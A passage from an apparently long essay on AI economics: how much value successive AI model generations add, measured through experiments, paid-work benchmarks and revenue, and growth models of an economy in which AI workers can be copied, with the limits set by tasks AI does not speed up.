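Smith doubts that tools are enough. People who work together can share only what they can explain to one another, and some patterns may be too complicated for anyone to put into words. An AI system could use such a pattern without having to explain it.

Even if people are close to the bound, the last small improvement could be valuable. In the chip factory, an expert who went from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability would add only about $8,000 per batch. But on a project with 100 steps, a worker who gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes without a mistake 37 percent of the time, while one at 99.9 percent does so 90 percent of the time. The remaining gain depends on the length of the task as well as the worker's skill.

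Shulman's case doesn't depend on AI being cleverer than people. He accepts that more intelligence will barely help with some problems. Weather is chaotic, so even an economy a trillion times larger might extend detailed local forecasts by only a week or so. But an AI that only matched a professional who earns $100 an hour could work all 8,760 hours of the year, which comes to $876,000 at today's rates. That is more than four times what the professional earns in a normal working year, so reaching the bottom of Shulman's range of 4 to 16 requires no extra intelligence.

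He then imagines 50,000 such AIs for every person on Earth, and values their work at more than $50 billion a year per person "at today's prices". Prices would not stay the same, just as a million factory engineers aren't worth a million times one engineer's wage. The stronger part of his argument is that a larger population can produce more without being any cleverer, as Japan does compared with Singapore. But buildings and equipment have to catch up first, so copied experts would keep roughly their present value only if the equipment multiplied with them.

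## How much more each new generation of AI models is worth

Developers have now released enough AI models that researchers can estimate their value from how people use and buy them, instead of guessing from brain sizes or wages. Researchers can give people better and worse models for the same task and compare the results, or track sales from one model to the next.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

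### From computing power to value

The logarithm means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so every step costs ten times as much as the one before. This can keep paying off only if value rises much faster than intelligence. Suppose each extra unit of intelligence multiplies value by the same factor. If C is computing power, I is intelligence and V is value, then:

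I = ln C

V = e^(k × I) = e^(k × ln C) = C^k

k is the elasticity of value with respect to computing power. Ten times as much computing power multiplies value by 3.2 if k is 0.5, by 10 if k is 1, and by 32 if k is 1.5.

If k is above 1, each extra dollar of computing adds more value than the last. If k is below 1, spending can be very profitable at first, but extra spending eventually adds less value than it costs. Suppose $1 billion of computing produces a model worth $10 billion, and k is 0.5. The most profitable amount to spend is $25 billion, which produces a model worth $50 billion. Spending $100 billion would produce a model worth $100 billion, leaving no profit. Exponential value therefore supports Altman's conclusion about investment only if k is at least 1.

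His claim is stronger, because superexponential value means that k rises. Suppose the first tenfold increase in computing power doubles a model's value, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. Then k is 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and finally 1.2, so value would grow by a smaller factor than computing power for three steps, and by an increasingly larger factor after that if the pattern continued. If computing power grew at a steady rate, value would also grow at a steady rate with a constant k, but its growth would speed up with a rising k.

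Comparing two AI models can't show whether k is rising, because some constant k fits any two points. A test needs at least three successive models, a measure of each one's value in money, and the same group of buyers throughout, so that gaining customers doesn't count as improving the model. Altman gives no such data.

### The same task with a better model

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that vary the model and hold the task fixed. For the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he recruited 300 professional translators. Each translated one text alone and then five more, either without AI or with one of 13 language models, which he assigned at random. A text took about 10 minutes without AI and about 7 with it.

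For each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators took 12.3 percent less time and earned 16.1 percent more per minute, including bonuses for quality. A 70-fold increase, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, raised earnings per minute by about 30 percent. These gains imply a k of about 0.06. Slower translators gained more, taking 21 percent less time per tenfold increase, compared with 5 percent for faster ones.

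Merali (2025) repeated the design under the same title with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, using models from Llama-2 to GPT-5. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time by about 8 percent. The reduction was 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing. It was 4.8 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, for tasks that involved operating other software, such as making a project chart and emailing it. But participants had only a basic chatbot, so the 4.8 percent figure is a poor guide to agents that can operate the software themselves.

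Each tenfold increase in computation alone reduced the time taken by about 6 percent. This estimate is very uncertain, because chance would produce an effect at least that large about 31 percent of the time even if computation made no difference. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to computation and the rest to better algorithms. A reader of his summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, objected that newer models tend to have both more computation and better algorithms, so the estimate for computation probably includes some of the benefit of better algorithms.

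On the analysis and writing tasks, graders rated the quality of work by people without AI at an average of 3.5 out of 7, while the best models working alone scored above 6. People using AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse. Another reader pointed out that this lack of difference between models depends heavily on two unusual models, so it may not hold up. If the result does hold up, customers who edit everything an AI writes will lose much of the benefit of a better one.

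Neither experiment could have detected superexponential value. In the second, participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and $30 for a good one, so a brilliant submission earned no more than a good one. Both also used tasks that people could already do without AI, whereas a much better model might be valuable mainly for work that earlier models could not do at all.

### Whole projects that clients would accept

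Some newer tests give AI systems work that people were paid to do. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat the professional in about 39 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5.2, released that December, did so in about 71 percent.

The same GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

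Results on this test have improved quickly. When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects (about 6 of the 240). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2 percent. Less than eight months after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent (about 38 projects) for Fable 5.

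Better models were only part of the reason. The testers also gave the agents more professional software and added a second AI to criticise each draft. They raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt used its whole budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but the model that finishes more projects may still cost more per finished project.

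A steady improvement in quality can produce a sudden rise in accepted work. An animation that is 80 percent finished is worth little to a client, but one that is just good enough earns the full fee. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure AI's performance on text tasks, and found broad, continuous gains with little evidence of abrupt jumps. The Remote Labor Index could still rise abruptly if many projects were just below the standard clients accept.

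Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. Their employer, Epoch AI, has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. Work like that is worth less than 65 percent of an employee's pay if somebody has to find and fix the rest. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the successors to both models and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

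Automatic grading can also exaggerate the gain from one generation to the next. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with people on earlier models, with both accepting about 3 percent of projects. But the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share people accepted. It still ranked the models correctly, so its scores were a much better guide to which model had improved than to how much.

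### What customers pay for

Revenue measures value in money, but it rises with the number of customers as well as the quality of the models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Over the same years, its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue per gigawatt therefore stayed at around $10 billion while the company went from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This fits a k of about 1, but the ratio could also have stayed flat if the models had never improved, because ten times as many customers need about ten times as many chips.

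Customers switch to better models when they can. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users were sending three times as many requests to its large reasoning models as seven months earlier. Their total requests rose only 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Use of the best models grew somewhat faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, but the correlation was 0.34 across only 19 departments, which could easily be chance.

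The extra price people pay for the best model depends on competition as well as usefulness, so it doesn't directly measure how much more that model is worth. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models at one point cost 83 times as much per token as ordinary ones. Two quarters later they cost about half as much as ordinary ones, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap reasoning model. Customers no longer had to pay extra for reasoning, even though it was just as useful as before.

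Prices for a given level of ability fall quickly for the same reason. Altman puts the decline at about tenfold a year, and says that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But the list price of input tokens fell only sixfold, from $30 per million for GPT-4 at launch to $5 for GPT-4o. His figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model priced 100 to 200 times lower than GPT-4.

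Newer cheap models also catch up with older expensive ones, so a developer that charges extra for its best model has to keep replacing it. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5 percent on a test of banking, law and consulting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, while the earlier and more expensive Fable 5.1 scored 68.6 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the two may be equally good.

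Lower prices may not bring in much more money. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent in the short run, so total spending hardly changes. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But that study compares cheap models with expensive ones, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price.

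The value of a better model also varies greatly by use. Demand in programming is mostly for models close to the best available, while a cheaper one is often good enough for other uses. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) represents this by giving each customer a minimum quality, below which a model is useless to them. The value of an improvement then depends on how many customers have a minimum between the old quality and the new one, so a small improvement that reaches many customers' minimums can be worth more than a large one that reaches none.

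In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They expect the value of the best models to become more concentrated in fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. If they are right, an average over all office work will understate what a new generation is worth to the customers who need it most.

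To estimate how much more AI is worth to its users than they pay for it, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for the country's roughly 82 million users in 2024. The leading AI companies earned only about $7 billion from American users that year. People may exaggerate in such surveys, but they would have to exaggerate more than tenfold to account for the difference. However, the survey measures the value of having any generative AI, and most of that value might come from abilities that cheap models already have. Measuring the value of a new generation would require asking people how much money they would want in return for going back to the previous one.

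### One better model or ten weaker ones

A customer can spend the same money on one attempt by an expensive model or several by a cheap one. Suppose the cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while the expensive one costs $10 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A success then costs $5 on average with the cheap model and $12.50 with the expensive one. If a person also has to spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs $105 with the cheap model and $37.50 with the expensive one. The expensive model is therefore the better buy when checking needs an expert, but not when it is automatic, as when a computer can test whether a program runs.

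Extra attempts help much less if the model almost never succeeds. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 89 percent of the time, but if each has a 1 percent chance, that falls to about 10 percent. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures would be lower.

Company planning is one case where a cheaper model is nearly as good as a more expensive one. *RehearsalBench* (2026) measures how much value a company gains from models' plans for changing it. OpenAI's Astra added 6.8 percent for $14.00 per run, Sol added 6.5 percent for $2.47, and a DeepSeek model added 5.3 percent for $0.46. Price was generally a poor guide to performance. Fable cost the most but came fourth, and Gemini Flash added almost nothing despite costing about as much as Sol.

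The same choice arises when a developer decides how large a model to train. Under a standard training recipe, 100 times as much training computation produces a model about 10 times as large, which takes about 10 times as much computation to run. The same chips could instead run ten copies of the smaller model. If there is enough work for all ten, the larger model is the better use of those chips only if its work is worth more than ten times as much as the work of one smaller copy, which requires a k above 0.5. Merali's estimates are far below that, so for short tasks that small models can already do, more copies would be worth more than a larger model.

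### From code to finished software

AI has advanced furthest in software, but much of the gain there can disappear before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

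| Stage of work | Amount after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers made 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases. On average, a 10 percent increase in commits was associated with an increase of about 2.5 percent in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review the changes and decide what to release.

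Even the extra releases may not have reached many users. More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces the study covered, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

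Better models did make a difference at the start of this chain. Among the earliest users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits was stable under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same, had no such rise, which suggests that the better model caused it, rather than practice with the tool. Releases also rose more with the newer tools, by about 10 percent with autocomplete and a further 20 percent with agents that work alongside the developer. But the data on developers end in December 2025, before most of the models in the latest tests of paid work were released.

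### Which curve fits so far

The measurements give very different values of k. The table uses training computation for the translators and all of OpenAI's computing for its revenue. The other two rows use training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that efficiency triples each year.

| Measure | Increase in value | Increase in computing | Implied k |
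|---|---|---|---|
| Translators' earnings per minute | 1.16 times | 10 times | 0.06 |
| Professionals' work per hour, over one year | 1.09 times | About 18 times | 0.03 |
| Freelance projects completed, over about eight months | 6.3 times | About 7 times | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2023 to 2025 | 10 times | 9.5 times | 1.0 |

The first two rows understate the value of AI itself because they include work that people would have done without it. Translators with AI produced about 45 percent more per hour than those without it. A model with ten times the training computation would raise that advantage to about 66 percent, making the AI's own contribution about 1.45 times as large. That puts k at 0.16, still far below 1. The last two rows probably overstate AI's value, because OpenAI also gained customers and the freelance test used better tools and larger budgets over time.

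For help with short tasks, value rose slowly with computing power from Llama-2 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025. A straight line, in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of value, fits about as well as an exponential. For whole freelance projects, an exponential fits better, but the data cover only about eight months, during which the share of projects AI could complete rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent.

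Altman's claim requires k to rise, and neither range shows that it does. On the freelance test, the share of completed projects doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and rose 1.9-fold between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Three more doublings would put it above 100 percent. Total value could keep growing exponentially only if models moved on to other valuable work as they finished with this kind. Plenty of such work is left. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on work in the fields where they expect the best models to earn most, and the highest score on their test, *GDPx*, was 12 percent.

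## What happens to output when workers can be copied

Economic growth could speed up a great deal even if AI never did any job better than a skilled person, as long as businesses could buy AI workers the way they now buy machines.

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more people, so each added machine is worth less than the last. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. They make people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use them. In a standard growth model, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by about 23 percent. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only about 23 percent. Machines also wear out, and eventually all investment goes into replacing them, so lasting growth has to come from better technology.

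Doubling both workers and machines would double output, because the economy could run a second copy of every factory. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, but labour in rich countries is not, since people there don't have more children when they earn more. AI and robots that could do people's work would make labour accumulable.

### Adding AI workers to the equation

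Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start with the extreme case, in which machines can do everything people do. Output is then a simple sum:

Y = p × K + h × L

K is the number of machines, including AI systems and robots, and L is the number of people. Each machine produces p a year and each person produces h. Output is measured in machines, so p is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year.

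Suppose the economy invests a share s of its output in new machines, and a share d of the existing ones wears out each year. It then gains s × Y − d × K machines. Once there are so many machines that people's part of the output hardly matters, Y is close to p × K. Dividing the gain by K gives the growth rate:

growth rate of K = s × p − d

K no longer appears on the right side of the equation, so growth doesn't slow down as machines pile up. If p is 1, s is 30 percent and d is 10 percent, the economy grows by 20 percent a year with no new ideas. The growth rate stays at 20 percent as long as p, s and d stay the same, but if better technology raises p every year, the growth rate rises every year too.

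The table compares three imaginary economies with these values of s and d. All three start with the same machines and output. For simplicity, the last two leave out what people produce.

| Economy | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 | Growth in year 30 | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need people, no new technology | 5.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 1.4 times |
| Machines replace people, no new technology | 20% | 20% | 20% | 6.2 times |
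| Machines replace people, p rises 2% a year | 22% | 28% | 46% | 9.5 times |

Growth in the last economy is superexponential, but output never reaches a singularity because p improves at a fixed pace. If the extra machines also did research, p would improve faster as the economy grew, and output could reach a singularity, depending on how research works.

Copying workers doesn't guarantee fast growth. American output was about $29 trillion in 2024, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the country's capital stock at $70 trillion, so the country produces about 41 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If machines that replaced people produced no more than that per dollar, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its machines to wear each year would grow by only about 3 percent a year. The growth rate depends on p, the yearly output per dollar of machines, and 1/p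 is the number of years a machine takes to produce output worth its own price.

### How quickly a chip could pay for itself

Shulman estimated this payback time in his interview with 80,000 Hours. An H100, the chip he compares to a human brain, cost about $30,000 in 2024. If it did work that pays $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous use. That makes p about 29.

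No AI system can yet do a professional's whole job, so the example assumes software that doesn't exist. It also assumes that pay stays at $100 an hour, although each additional AI worker would earn less. At $10 an hour, the chip would take 3,000 hours, or about four months, to earn back its price. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for three years of use and another $30,000 for electricity, so a chip in constant use would break even at about $2.30 an hour. Pay could therefore fall a long way before investors stopped buying chips, but the payback time would lengthen from days to years.

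Chips would also become more expensive if everyone wanted them at once. Shulman points out that TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. It normally spreads the cost of its equipment over many years. To recover that $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Even if the price of an H100 rose by the same factor, to about $73,000, a chip earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in a month.

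Energy production would take longer to double. The best solar panels need somewhat less than a year to produce the energy that went into making them, or about two-thirds of a year in a sunny desert. Those figures include only each panel's share of the energy used to build the factory, but to double production within a year, manufacturers would have to spend all of that energy at the start. Shulman expects better technology to cut the doubling time to about a month, but this is a guess about technology that hasn't been invented yet.

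Much of the economy's work also requires a body. Shulman assumed an industrial robot would cost $50,000 to $100,000, but some robots now cost far less. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At $100,000, it would take about four and a half months. These prices cover only the body, however, and no robot on sale can replace a typical worker.

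Robots don't have to get cheaper for this to happen. Trammell and Korinek show that if wages keep rising while the price of a robot that can do all human work stays the same, businesses will eventually find the robot worth buying, however expensive it was at first.

### How fast the whole economy could copy itself

A short payback time for chips or robots doesn't mean the whole economy could double that fast, because making them takes steel, electricity, factories and machine tools, which need their own suppliers. Binder estimates how fast all these industries could grow together, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots do all the labour, production methods stay as they were in 2017, and nearly all output goes into expansion. Physical output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years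 if construction takes a realistic amount of time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. *The industrial explosion* also estimates about one doubling a year with existing physical technology.

This growth is much faster than today's mainly because more of the output is reinvested. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without more workers to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested half of its output would double in size every 20 months.

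Growth starting from today's factories would be slower. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction at first, and total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years, according to *The industrial explosion*.

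Binder's figure also measures physical quantities, not GDP. As machines became plentiful, their prices would fall, so doubling their number would less than double the value of output. He leaves out GDP on purpose because prices would change too much for it to mean much. That is reasonable for estimating how many drones or houses a country could build, but it makes his figure an unreliable guide to economic growth as it is usually defined.

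Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which land and minerals can't be copied and their owners always receive a fixed share of income. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't accumulate. Today that share is about 67 percent, nearly all of it wages, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year supports growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced workers, only the resource share would remain. If that share were 5 percent, which is higher than the actual figure, the same technological progress would support growth of 20 percent a year. The growth rate in this model would rise more than tenfold, but scarce land would keep it from rising indefinitely, and growth would eventually stop without new technology.

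### How cheap AI workers would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to think AI could push growth above 30 percent a year. One reason, discussed earlier, is the one-time rise in output from automating most tasks. The other two depend on copying workers.

The simpler one is that AI workers could multiply quickly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output pays for AI workers and for ordinary capital such as buildings, and technology stays the same. If c is the cost of an AI worker as productive as an average American one, rearranging their condition for explosive growth gives:

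growth rate = 30% × s × ($150,000 ÷ c)^0.7

Growth is proportional to the share of output invested, and doubling the cost of an AI worker, c, cuts growth by about 38 percent. The paper's best guess for c is $15,000, the price of enough computing to match a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second. The paper leaves out robots, so the table adds their cost using the prices above.

| What an AI worker consists of | Cost | Growth if the economy invests 20% | Investment needed for 30% growth |
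|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| Computing and a $30,000 robot | $45,000 | 14% | 43% |
| Computing and a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% | 83% |
| Computing only, if the brain does ten times as much | $150,000 | 6% | 100% |

Western countries have often invested around 20 percent of their output, and some East Asian countries about 40 percent. So growth could be explosive if AI workers needed only chips, but would be borderline if each also needed a cheap robot. Many wouldn't need one, since much work is done at a desk. The formula also leaves out wear. If 30 percent of everything wore out each year, the economy in the top row would have to invest 40 percent instead of 20. But computing also gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a figure of about 2.5 years for its price to halve. At that rate, a cost of $150,000 would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years,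 unless demand for AI workers pushed prices back up.

Their other reason is that AI workers would also do research. Suppose that doubling all the machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^b. Growth accelerates if b plus the return to research is above 1. For the whole American economy the return is only about 0.32, so b must exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines and AI workers must raise output by at least 60 percent. A second copy of every factory should nearly double output, so growth could accelerate even though ideas get harder to find quite fast. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for AI research on a fixed stock of chips, where the return alone must exceed 1, because here the number of chips grows too.

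Erdil and Besiroglu take fairly seriously the objection that people may not want all the extra output. When a population doubles, there are twice as many customers, who want more of the same goods. AI workers aren't customers, so the same number of people would have to find uses for far more output each. It might be hard to give them much more of value without inventing better products. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people would gladly live as the richest people in their country already do, which needs no new inventions. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output growing 30 percent a year would take almost nine years to increase tenfold, so a lack of wants is unlikely to stop an explosion early on.

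Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate, because it relies on applying growth models far outside any conditions in which economists have tested them.

### People, ideas and the feedback loop that stopped

Higher output may have increased the supply of labour once before. For most of history, Davidson argues, more output meant more food, which let the population grow. More people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Ideas strengthen this loop because any number of people can use the same one. Doubling the number of farms and farmers doubles the harvest, and if the larger population also finds better ways of farming, the harvest more than doubles. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only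 a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

The loop ended around 1880, when birth rates in developed countries started falling even though incomes were rising. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. If AI systems could replace workers, more output would again lead to more labour, and Davidson expects by default that growth would start accelerating.

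Davidson used several growth models to examine whether the acceleration ended for a different reason, such as ideas getting harder to find. The models suggest that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still risen with output, despite the diminishing returns to research. By the same theory, growth should slow if population growth slows and AI doesn't replace researchers, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible.

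Researchers dispute how well the historical record supports this account. As evidence for it, Davidson cites a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. The probability of a chance match is 1 in 120, but the regions could easily have differed in other ways that affected both population and technology.

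In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reexamined the early data and found most of it extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued a longer trend. It could equally have been a single jump. Hanson describes it that way in IEEE Spectrum, with output doubling about every 900 years for several millennia and then, after a transition of a few centuries, about every 15 years.

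In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 were too poor to use, but he thought dropping them removed evidence on both sides. In the only period with decent data, since 1500, growth accelerated over centuries, which fits badly with the idea of a few long stretches of constant growth.

The economist David Roodman, who had fitted an accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC, replied to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output. That means a c of 2 in the equation where output Y increases by a × Y^c per year. Roodman's estimate of c was about 1.55, and anything above 1 still leads to a singularity. But he also reported that his model, when fitted to the data up to 1700, gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it was in 1820.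 He therefore accepts that growth may speed up in bursts.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration, which is about as much as anyone can conclude from them. The case that AI would speed up growth doesn't depend heavily on whether past acceleration was steady. It depends mostly on what AI workers could do and what they would cost, and ancient population data have no bearing on either. If growth rose in sudden jumps instead, that wouldn't be reassuring unless someone could explain why there won't be another. Davidson estimates a more than one in three chance that AI able to replace all human workers would lead to explosive growth.

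### When output follows computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less dramatic conclusion from similar assumptions. In his model, AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and the amount needed differs from job to job. Eventually AI does some of every kind of work that the economy can't grow without. From then on, a person who does an hour of such work is worth exactly the computing power this saves. Leaving out any less essential work that only people still do, output becomes:

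Y = v × (Q + H)

Q is the total computing power available, H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and v is the output from each unit of computing power. As Q grows, H becomes negligible compared with Q, and output grows at the same rate as computing power.

Growth could look explosive during the transition. Suppose H is 100, Q starts at 1, and computing power doubles every year. Output grows by 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second, 14 percent in the fifth and 84 percent in the tenth. Growth would then level off at 100 percent a year, the rate at which computing power grew throughout, although an economist watching the earlier figures might expect a singularity.

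Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If that continued, it would match the American labour force of 165 million in a little over three years.

In Restrepo's model, wages can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as output grows. Total wages still end up no lower than before AI, because otherwise a group of workers could do better by producing things on their own the old way. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if the workers have to compete with AI businesses for something scarce, such as land. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise, stagnate or fall, depending on how closely machines resemble people, how scarce resources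 are, and whether investors switch from buying equipment for human workers to buying robots.

In Restrepo's model, growth is faster if AI also does research, but it remains steady. If computing power grows 30 percent a year and ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues calculated for the whole economy, output grows about 40 percent a year. He concludes that a singularity would need an explosion in computing power itself.

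Restrepo's model can't produce accelerating growth because he assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a richer economy can buy more AI workers, whose research makes the next ones more productive. Growth would stay steady, as Restrepo expects, only if chip factories and power stations kept expanding at the same percentage rate no matter how rich and inventive the economy became.

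## How tasks that AI does not speed up hold back output

Copying workers leads to very fast growth only if the copies can do nearly all the work the economy needs. If people still have to do part of it, that part can limit total output. Suppose an architect takes 2 months to design a house, the city takes 4 months to approve it and builders take 10 months to put it up. AI that designs the house in a second shortens the process from 16 months to 14, and making the AI a thousand times faster again would save less than a second more.

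Many economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers do, mainly because tasks that AI does not speed up hold back output. Conversable Economist (2026), summarising a paper by Charles Jones, expects AI to have only a modest effect for at least a decade or two, even though Jones thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

### Combining tasks that need one another

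The formula that Kording and Marinescu applied to physical work and intelligence extends to any number of tasks:

Y = [a₁ × X₁^ρ + a₂ × X₂^ρ + …]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Each X is the amount of one task that people or machines do, and each a is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

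1/Y = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + …

If every X is 1, output is also 1. If AI then makes half of all tasks infinitely productive, their terms fall to zero. The terms for the other half still add up to 0.5, so output only doubles, to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

The people who used to do the automated tasks could move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then has twice as many workers, so its X is 2, the terms add up to 0.25, and output quadruples. If AI automates 90 percent of tasks, output rises tenfold if nobody moves and a hundredfold if everybody does. The hundredfold figure assumes that a former accountant is as good a nurse as the existing nurses, so the actual increase is probably somewhere between the two.

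The table shows how much output rises at other elasticities.

| Elasticity between tasks | Half of tasks 100 times as productive, nobody moves | Half infinitely productive, nobody moves | Half infinitely productive, workers move | 90% infinitely productive, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
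| 0.75 | 4.5 times | 8 times | 16 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30 times | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

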